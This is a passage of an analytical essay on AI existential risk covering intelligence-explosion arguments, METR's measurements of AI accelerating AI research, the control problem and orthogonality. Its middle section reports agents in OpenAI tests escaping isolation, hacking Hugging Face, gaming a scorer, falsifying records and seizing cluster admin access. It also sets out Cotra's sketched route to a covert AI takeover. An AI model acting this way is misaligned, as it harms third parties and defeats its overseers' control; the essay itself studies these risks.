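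How long each generation takes also matters. If AI systems design their successors and each generation runs twice as fast as the last, the first might take two years, the second one year and the third six months. If this continued, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. That is physically impossible, but Chalmers points out that a large gain in speed could produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion even if intelligence rose only a little.

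A standard equation combines ability and time:

dI/dt = kI^a

Here, I is ability, dI/dt is how fast it grows, and k is a constant that sets the initial pace. The exponent a measures how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. Better AI does more research, which raises a, but further discoveries get harder, which lowers it. The table shows what happens if ability starts at 1 and grows at an initial rate of 10% a year.

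| Value of a | Kind of growth | Time to multiply ability by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (below 1) | Continues forever, but the percentage rate falls | 180 years |
| 1 | Exponential, at a constant percentage rate | 46 years |
| 2 (above 1) | Hyperbolic: the percentage rate rises, and ability becomes infinite after 10 years | 9.9 years |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation can hold only temporarily when a is above 1. Even when a is below 1, the equation has no ceiling, so it can't describe cases where growth stops, as in the halving example. Still, it makes the disagreement more exact. People who expect an explosion usually think a will be above 1 for long enough for AI to far exceed human ability.

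### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has given good reason to expect self-improving AI to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful concept and that AI may approach the human level, but he doubts that its intelligence would grow as the hypothesis claims.

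Fast growth is common but rarely lasts. World population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad thinks the claim that explosive growth will be sustained is extraordinary, and that its proponents need to provide extraordinary evidence.

Thorstad then gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more work. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the US; by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving on schedule from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies used more labour and capital as the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that AI systems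 doing research would face the same difficulty, since the problems are hard regardless of who works on them.

Bottlenecks are another reason to doubt that AI would come to exceed humans by far. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Progress also faces physical limits, since building chip factories and power stations takes time and the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten atoms across.

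Thorstad cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. The number of transistors in the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad also finds the positive arguments weak. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. The difference in their design ability was fairly small, yet Turing invented the computer and the average person invented nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He also objects that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than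 he was but couldn't have designed a computer.

Bostrom's more detailed argument calculates the rate at which AI improves by dividing the design effort going into it by the effort each improvement requires. He offers reasons to think that design effort will be high while the effort required stays low. For example, once engineers have simulated one human brain, they might quickly find ways to make the simulation run faster. Thorstad accepts that this could happen, but sees no reason to think such improvements would continue long enough to produce superintelligence.

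The fishing argument is weaker than it looks, because harder discoveries don't slow progress if research effort grows fast enough to compensate, as happened with computer chips. Companies can't hire human researchers at an ever-increasing rate, but they can run more copies of an AI researcher and then replace them all with a better model. Thorstad himself notes that proponents use models, by Tom Davidson and David Roodman, that already include diminishing research productivity. The dispute is about whether AI would add research effort faster than discoveries get harder, which a general tendency towards diminishing returns can't settle.

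Bottlenecks are a stronger objection, because extra researchers don't help if everyone is waiting for an experiment to finish. But research might still become much faster despite them, and at ten times its former speed it would make a decade of progress in a year.

The evidence about performance depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in rating therefore means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers anticipated this problem, noting that for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is almost certainly another, perhaps logarithmic, on which it doesn't.

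Thorstad invited proponents to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential gains. One candidate is the "time horizon" used by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of coding task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it doubled about every 3.5 months among recent models, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. But it covers only coding, and an AI that can do a task twice as long isn't necessarily twice as intelligent.

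### AI research by AI

Until recently, AI did hardly any AI research, so arguments about an intelligence explosion had to rely on analogies with drugs, chips and Turing. Researchers can now try to measure the feedback directly.

METR began with a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI help and others without it. In February, METR (2026) reported that tools from early 2025 had slowed these developers down, but newer ones seemed to speed them up. By then the measurements were becoming unreliable. In an update on the trial, METR (2026) explained that the data increasingly lacked the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, mainly because they had come to expect so much from it. The trial therefore probably underestimated the speed-up.

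However, faster coding doesn't speed up research to the same degree. This is an example of Thorstad's bottleneck within a single workplace. Thomas Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's figures on code output prompted a discussion of this problem. If work other than coding takes up half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, even instantaneous coding would at most double their useful output.

The best evidence on research as a whole comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment's methods. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment,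 but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

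Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the pace of AI progress would be more impressive than it sounds, because AI improves through both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

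Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, doubling output without more experiments takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

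Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve. The agreement is striking but should not carry much weight. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) said the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the small sample, the survey's wording and people's poor record at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

METR's evidence on diminishing returns matters most, but outsiders have to take METR's word for it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That would suggest that the slowdown Thorstad expects has not begun. It wouldn't refute him, because he accepts that growth often holds steady or even increases in the early stages of research, and expects it to fall later. Anthropic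 redacted the analysis behind METR's finding. METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR also disclosed that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

On the public evidence, AI is very probably speeding up AI research at one leading company, so the feedback loop that Good imagined has begun to operate in some form. It is less clear whether this loop will lead to an explosion. A single increase in the rate of progress could mean that a is above 1, or that k has risen once and will stay at its new level. Epoch AI found a similar increase in 2024, when several measures of AI progress sped up, apparently because companies introduced models trained to reason step by step. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

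### The forecast of November 2026

Five days after METR's assessment appeared, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its predictions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This means AI so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The second milestone is close to superintelligence, though Bostrom's definition requires AI to greatly exceed people. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount.

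The group calculated from METR's figures that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. The group then projected forward in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research skill in a straight line gave a date in 2027 even without further acceleration, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to the runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027.

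Several of these methods rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If one company's recent progress turned out to be unusual, most of the estimates would be wrong.

The group's earlier forecasts also changed considerably. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August the forecasts barely changed. Checking the group's record in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace of the group's *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.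 Honest forecasters should revise often when the evidence changes quickly, but frequent revision is a reason to treat the latest date as tentative.

The forecast will be wrong if 2027 ends without a deliberate slowdown and the leading companies would still rather keep their human researchers. "Substantial deliberate slowdown" needs a definition in advance, or any delay could count as one. Evidence against the forecast could also appear sooner:

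- The rate of progress at Anthropic stays near twice its old level or falls back. If AI's contribution compounds, the rate should continue to rise.
- Researchers' productivity rises sharply while the pace of progress doesn't. That would suggest that discoveries are getting harder about as fast as AI adds effort, as Thorstad expects to happen sooner or later.
- Other companies that use AI just as heavily in their research show no comparable acceleration.
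- AI improves mainly at tasks with answers that a computer can check, and remains poor at choosing which research to pursue.

Failed predictions are also a reason for caution. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky once predicted a singularity by 2021. The present forecast, unlike those, rests on measurements of AI doing the relevant work, but the measurements cover about one year.

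### Without an explosion

AI could come to exceed humans by far without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in twenty. Human engineers could in principle sustain this ordinary exponential growth. Vold and Harris cite Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technologies, who makes the similar point that an AI doesn't need any drive to improve itself if people have strong incentives to improve it. Diminishing returns might slow this kind of progress too, but it doesn't require the growth rate to rise.

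Drexler also argues that AI might pose an existential risk before it reaches superintelligence. Russell's concern about narrow systems in charge of something critical, such as military decisions, leads to the same conclusion. In response to critics of an intelligence explosion, the philosopher Riley Harris likewise argues that AI only broadly as capable as people could plausibly lead to existential catastrophe (abstract in the Future of Life Institute's profile *Riley Harris*). In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Amadori, Behrens and colleagues describe how people might gradually give up control as AI replaces them throughout the economy, politics and society.

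These routes weaken Thorstad's critique as an argument against existential risk from AI, but some of them do not support the superintelligence hypothesis, because in them AI of roughly human ability causes the catastrophe.

An explosion would still make loss of control more likely, because it would leave less time to respond. With exponential growth at 10% a year, a hundredfold improvement takes 46 years, and people could learn from the failures of many weaker systems along the way. In the hyperbolic example it takes just under ten years, and more than nine-tenths of the improvement comes in the last year. Amadori and colleagues add that when progress compounds, even a small lead could grow until no competitor could catch up, so there might be no comparable system to keep the leading one in check.

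## Whether people could keep control of a more capable system

The control problem argument links greater ability to loss of control through premise P2, that people may be unable to control a system with a decisive strategic advantage over them.

### The gorilla comparison

Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet people decide whether gorillas have forests to live in. Bostrom attributes this to the human advantage in general intelligence. Russell writes that gorillas "essentially have no future beyond that which we deign to allow", and he uses the term "the gorilla problem" for the prospect of people ending up in the same position. Vold and Harris identify this as the idea behind P2. The biological difference doesn't have to be large. The human and gorilla lines separated around ten million years ago, and gorillas share almost 98% of their genes with humans (Campanella 2024, *Which AI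 Risks Matter?*).

The comparison assumes that people control other species largely because they are more intelligent, which Vold and Harris state but don't defend. History gives some reason to doubt it. Humans have had brains about as large as today's for roughly 300,000 years, and for most of that time they were fairly rare and posed no threat to gorillas as a species. Then people became numerous. They accumulated tools and knowledge that nobody could have worked out alone, and they built institutions, such as markets and armies, that let millions of strangers act together. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), the best-known critics of the view that superintelligence would escape control, likewise trace human power to tools rather than raw intelligence in *AI as Normal Technology*.

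This weakens the comparison but doesn't refute it. Gorillas have had just as long to accumulate culture and have accumulated very little, presumably because they can't learn enough from one another. Intelligence therefore looks necessary for dominance but not sufficient, and an AI system would also need things like accumulated knowledge, large numbers and institutions. It would start with the first two, since training teaches a model much of what people have written, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. It might not have institutions, because it isn't obvious that copies of a model would organise themselves for a purpose nobody gave them.

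The comparison is also weak because gorillas never designed a human, tested one before release or controlled its power supply. People can also control others who are more able than they are. A company's board can dismiss the chief engineer even if none of its members is an engineer. But the board can also hire another engineer to check the first one's work, and it can call on courts and police. Its position would be much weaker if nobody on its side could understand the work.

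### Why supervision gets harder

Vold and Harris also argue for P2 from opacity and unpredictability. A system is opaque if people can't tell why it does what it does, and unpredictable if they can't tell what it will do next. Their example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Some of its winning moves surprised its engineers and human experts, who struggled to interpret them even afterwards. Vold and Harris infer that a similar system in a more critical role could get out of control before anyone could intervene.

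But nobody lost control of AlphaGo. It could only choose where to place stones, so its surprising moves could at worst lose a game. Unpredictability rules out one method of control, in which a person understands and approves each action before the system takes it, but other methods still work, such as limiting what the system can do. A bank can't predict what each cashier will do, so it limits how much money each can reach. AlphaGo therefore supports P2 mainly for systems with a very wide range of possible actions, such as an agent with a computer and an internet connection.

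Speed makes the problem worse, as Wiener saw in 1960, because a correct alarm is useless if it comes too late. Copying also makes it worse, because an AI model is a set of files that can run in many places, and switching it off in one place might leave it running in another. Copies also share faults, so if one copy would break a rule under certain conditions, a thousand copies might all break it under the same conditions.

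The most troubling reason for doubt is that a system's good record might be no evidence that people can control it. A system with goals its developers would reject might work out that they would retrain it if they knew. It would then have an incentive to behave well while it is weak and to act on its own goals only when nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. Amadori and colleagues' list of routes to extinction described by experts includes a version in which a single system cooperates at first and then suddenly takes over.

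If this is right, testing gets less informative as systems get more capable, because a safe system and a dangerous one that waits to act would both pass. The argument assumes that the system has lasting goals and can hide them without making a mistake. Earlier and weaker systems would probably be worse at hiding their goals, so people should get some warning, but it would help only if they recognised it and acted on it.

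### Taking control and being given it

A system that waits and then strikes would cause an active loss of control, but people can also lose control passively, bit by bit. A bank might let an AI system recommend loans, then approve small ones, then approve all of them. If the staff who could have checked its decisions leave and the bank doesn't replace them, the off switch will still work, but nobody could run the bank after pressing it. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that people have lost control if they hold it in name but can't exercise it in practice.

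This route doesn't require a system to be more intelligent than the people it replaces. It also calls for different precautions. Stronger isolation might stop a system from breaking out, but it wouldn't keep a manager from lifting the restrictions because a competitor has already done so.

The two routes can combine, since a system that already runs a company's computers has less control left to seize. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They expect economic and strategic pressure to push society towards this state. They think solving alignment would not remove the danger, because even a system with entirely good goals could malfunction.

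People do not always lose power when they give it to AI systems. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* separates the two, asking whether people would be disempowered even if AI systems gained substantial power. A country might let AI run its air traffic control but keep the trained staff and legal authority to take it back, though it might not keep paying for staff it rarely used.

### Capability and power

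Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed case against P2. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they call AI "normal" in the sense that people and institutions can keep control of it, as they have of other general-purpose technologies. Technologies as important as electricity and the internet count as normal in this sense. They argue that control depends on a system's power, meaning its ability to modify its environment, and that a more capable system doesn't automatically have more power.

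Narayanan and Kapoor's essay includes a diagram of two views of how capability could lead to loss of control. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, explains the difference. People who worry about superintelligence assume that capable systems will become powerful, so they concentrate on aligning them. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety depends mostly on the step between capability and power, where organisations and regulators decide what a system may do.

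In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend controls that already exist in other fields. Auditors can examine a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring can alert a person when the system departs from expected behaviour. The principle of least privilege, from computer security, limits each system to the access its task requires. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan expects specifying tasks and controlling AI to become a large part of human work.

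Stix and colleagues recommend similar limits. They distinguish a system's deployment context (what it is for and where it runs) from its affordances (the means it has of affecting the world) and its permissions (what it may do with those means). For example, an AI that drafts contracts needs to read a client's files but not to send emails or move money. Such limits work whatever the system's goals are, so nobody has to solve alignment or understand the system's reasoning first.

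Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to be cautious. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They give safety as a major reason. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, a confined system couldn't easily talk its guards into letting it out.

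The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes nearly all of this. It finds no reason to think persuasive ability stops at the human level, since exceptional people keep surpassing what earlier generations thought possible. It also argues that the boldest organisations will set the pace of adoption. While hospitals hesitated over official prediction tools, doctors started using chatbots, and one study found that 76% of them had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. The AI companies, where an intelligence explosion would begin, have few outside rules to slow them down.

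The evidence on adoption favours the AI Futures Project's view, at least for the companies that matter most to the hypothesis, since AI now writes most of their code. But people can use AI widely without giving it broad permission to act. For example, a doctor who asks a chatbot about a treatment plan has not given it the power to prescribe.

The AI Futures Project partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about control. It thinks monitoring and restrictions are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give people time to find something better, but it doubts they would hold against a superintelligence. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password is enough against every attacker except the Israeli intelligence service Mossad, which nothing can stop. Intelligence agencies therefore don't rely on computer security alone and take great care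 over whether their own staff are loyal, which is the equivalent of alignment.

The analogy is useful, but it assumes part of what it is supposed to prove. Mossad is dangerous because it has a budget, thousands of staff and the backing of a state. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, it already has power. The disputed question is how an AI system would gain such power from inside a restricted environment. People might give it the access it needed because it was useful, or it might find weaknesses in the restrictions that its developers had missed.

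### AI systems that check one another

Other AI systems could help people supervise a more capable one. An AI monitor can work as fast as the system it watches and read far more than any person could. Systems from different companies might expose one another's misconduct, and a system planning to seize power would have to consider how comparable systems would respond. Societies already control very able people in much this way, by having others of similar ability watch them.

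Proponents reply that if a small lead compounds, the leading system might have no equals. They also argue that monitors that are copies or close relatives of the system they watch may share its faults, and that AI systems might find it easier to cooperate with one another than with people. Even a stable balance between rival AI systems wouldn't necessarily protect anyone else, just as human states have checked one another for centuries with very little benefit to gorillas.

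How often AI systems would really cooperate against their instructions was a matter of speculation until the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate isolated environments and did not intend them to communicate with one another or reach the internet. Many of the exercises may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed during the incident.

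The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that include the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. When METR describes what agents believed or wanted, it relies mainly on this written reasoning.

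On July 8 an agent stuck on an impossible exercise left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the spot as a message board, and about 1,200 had joined by July 13. Roughly 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but went ahead anyway. At least one called it malicious and stayed out. The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

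They went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automated scorer. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected to find them stealing answers, but they had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise within hours of setting up the message board. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have got full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

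The agents also helped one another when they had nothing to gain. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, and others pressured agents near the end of their budgets to do the same. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries agents had falsified, again to deceive the scorer, though METR saw only small tests of this technique. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary of the investigation that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In a representative example of the worst cases, an agent submitted a malicious change to a company's code with a misleading description.

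The attack ended partly by accident. Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects an outside process killed them. The next day, Hugging Face locked out the rest. Some of these detected that they had lost access and responded by waiting.

Other activity continued for almost another week. Agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. On July 20 it connected the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion, which Hugging Face had announced four days earlier. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not known until then that its agents were responsible.

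### Unsanctioned action and permanent loss of control

The break-in shows that AI systems well short of superintelligence can get around the limits their developers set, act together in large numbers and attack a third party without anyone directing them to. It also involved something missing from the gorilla comparison, a crude institution that nobody had designed. The agents divided up the work, developed conventions for asking others to pause, and passed on their notes to successors with larger budgets. The institution worked unevenly, and OpenAI quotes one agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause.

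Opacity mattered less than Vold and Harris's argument would suggest. The agents wrote their plans in readable, often excited English, but nobody at OpenAI read enough of it in time. There was also far too much text for people to read unaided. METR used about $400,000 worth of AI processing for its investigation, mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the attack.

That reliance is a bad sign for the hope that AI systems will check one another. A LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* points to a footnote about the malicious code change. The AI reviewer that analysed the change failed to make clear that the agent's behaviour was deceptive, and a second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR found no specific evidence that either had done this intentionally, but a biased monitor would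 be a poor safeguard even if its bias was unintentional.

The incident also gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the tests, and the agents reached the internet through a shared service that had its own connection. They could not have done this from computers with no route to the outside. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on OpenAI's public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. The attack on Hugging Face stopped once people cut off the agents' access.

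However, limits on deployment protect people only if organisations apply them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, which obviously calls for strict isolation. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that good institutions could control AI at this level, but OpenAI failed to do so even though it had good reason to be careful.

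Cotra writes that, compared with known cases of AI cheating from six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She describes how the rest might happen. Agents would set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and disable the systems that could detect it. They would recruit newer and more capable models while the company handed over more and more of its work to AI. By the time people understood what had happened, governments and armies might depend on the same systems. Cotra expects frontier agents to be capable of the first step, the hidden operation, within about six months of the incident.

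Cotra's forecast deserves attention because she read the evidence at first hand, but her "more than 50%" is an impression rather than a measurement. The later steps may be much harder than the earlier ones. Cotra herself says that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to plan for the long term. They were trying to get a passing score on an exercise, which is very different from trying to outlast their developers. OpenAI had also assigned them hacking tasks, often impossible ones, so their behaviour may not be typical. However, similar misconduct had appeared during training on other kinds of task. One agent told to recreate a software package had instead broken into its testing system and copied the original.

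The investigation could not determine how much further the agents would have gone. OpenAI limited it to seven questions about roughly two and a half weeks of activity, and the agreement excluded the question of whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. Almost all of the evidence came from a single week, and METR had no access to the model mainly responsible. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report. Commenters on LessWrong objected that this meant the report was not fully independent, but METR stands by its conclusions.

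People regained control by ordinary means, such as cancelling passwords and stopping programs. A permanent loss of control would require agents that hide from people as well as scorers, keep running after their developers try to stop them, and keep enough computing power to continue. The July agents moved partway toward the first, since they learned to falsify the same records that a human investigator would read. METR's account doesn't show them attempting the other two.

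## Whether its goals and methods would be dangerous

An uncontrollable AI system might still do nothing that anyone would want to stop. Two premises of the control problem argument address this possibility. Under P3, such a system could have bad goals, and P4 gives a reason to expect harm even from goals that look innocent.

### Any goal with any level of intelligence

P3 rests on the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's 2012 version says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. The thesis gets its name from picturing intelligence and final goals as perpendicular, or orthogonal, axes of a graph, with agents possible at almost any point.

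Müller and Cannon (2021) use chess programs as a simple illustration in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. The programs differ greatly in strength but all have the same goal. A programmer could also change a strong program's goal without changing its skill, by flipping the sign of the score it tries to maximise so that it tries to lose.

Supporters of the thesis also draw on two ideas from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. One is that nobody can derive a statement about what ought to be from statements about what is. As Vold and Harris explain, a system might therefore be extremely intelligent and never arrive at any moral facts. The other is that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act. Someone who believes there is water in a glass will drink it only if they also want to. A system could likewise have all the right moral beliefs and no desire to act on them.

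Hume's second idea, about motivation, matters more for today's AI. A language model has learned from a vast number of human moral judgements and can predict them well, so it doesn't need to derive them from bare facts. But it may not act on them. Hume's view is controversial. Immanuel Kant held that more rational beings would have better moral insight and be more strongly moved by it. Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis can draw support from Hume but doesn't depend on him, because a stronger goal could outweigh moral beliefs even if they always motivate to some degree.

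### Would a superintelligence know better?

Many critics find it absurd that a machine could outthink everyone and still ruin the world for a trivial goal. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls the idea self-refuting, and the AI researcher Richard Loosemore calls it the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence". In one of Bostrom's scenarios, an AI covers the Earth with solar panels. The writer Michael Chorost replies that by the time an AI could imagine doing this, "it'll know that it would be morally wrong to do so". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that a superintelligence would be better than people at moral thinking and would therefore be benevolent.

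The usual reply is that knowing what people want is different from wanting it too. A good con artist understands what the victim wants and uses that understanding to steal from them. Similarly, a superintelligence could know that its designers never meant it to cover the Earth with solar panels and would be horrified if it did, but this knowledge would change its plans only if it gave some weight to what they meant.

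The critics have a better case now than when Bostrom wrote his book. His scenarios suggest a programmer writing down a goal that a machine then follows to the letter. Developers now start with a model that understands ordinary language and train it to do what people mean. A superintelligence built this way would be unlikely to take a request so literally. But training can only reward behaviour that the graders, whether people or programs, approve of. A system that understands its graders very well may learn to win their approval in ways they would reject if they knew more.

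Metzinger's argument also requires that better moral thinking lead to conclusions people would like. Müller and Cannon mention arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate this view. If a superintelligence accepted such an argument, strong moral motivation would make it more dangerous.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say escaping human control would take general intelligence, which includes the ability to question one's own goals, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at achieving a given goal.

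They argue that using the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises doesn't help. If both are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand all their life could come to see that it was pointless. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see why the system would escape control. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but it threatens nobody because it models nothing beyond the board.

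Steve Omohundro describes a chess computer that works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and that it can't play at all if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon reply that this reasoning already takes more than instrumental intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A chess computer that could think like the general should also be able to ask whether chess matters.

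Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. The argument for existential risk requires it to have thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not thoughts such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They think any line between the two kinds of thought is arbitrary.

One answer is that the line isn't arbitrary, because the first thought is about how to win, which is useful to any system that pursues winning. The second judges winning by some other standard, so it makes a difference only to a system that already cares about that standard. The improved AlphaGo could have both thoughts and act only on the first. On this reading, the orthogonality thesis is a claim about what a system might pursue and doesn't limit what it can think.

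Human reflection often works like this too. A parent who decides to work less and see more of their children already cared about the children. If an AI valued everything else only as a means to winning at Go, reflection might leave that goal unchanged. It might even give the AI a reason to protect the goal, since a later version that valued something else would win fewer games.

Müller and Cannon consider two repairs of their own to the argument. The first is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, which would leave a system nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals. They object that proponents would have to state and defend this assumption, and could then call human extinction bad only by their own standards. The second is to suppose that a system could see what is right but lack the motivation to do it. They accept that this might be possible but say it needs a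 substantial defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

The second repair weakens the argument less than Müller and Cannon suggest. Vold and Harris conclude only that a dangerous system is possible, and it is enough for that conclusion that one generally intelligent system could keep a bad goal. A forecast would also have to establish that such systems are likely. Müller and Cannon also accept that AI with purely instrumental intelligence could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe. If they are right, the danger comes from highly capable systems that never question their goals, and it remains even if a true superintelligence would be wise.

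### Why bad goals might be likely

The orthogonality thesis shows only that bad goals are possible. Anyone arguing that they are likely has to examine how developers produce a system's goals and how that process goes wrong. Vold and Harris give three reasons why alignment is hard, where alignment means making a system's goals match what people value.

The first difficulty is that people would have to identify their values, which they are often confused about and which appear to differ between cultures. If only happiness mattered in itself, developers would have one value to specify. If many things matter, as value pluralists believe, developers need the complete set, and some of the values may conflict in ways that nobody can resolve. Omissions are dangerous because a system has no reason to protect anything its objective leaves out. A travel planner told only to minimise journey time would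 pay any price to save a minute. Russell considers such omissions one of the most common forms of misalignment.

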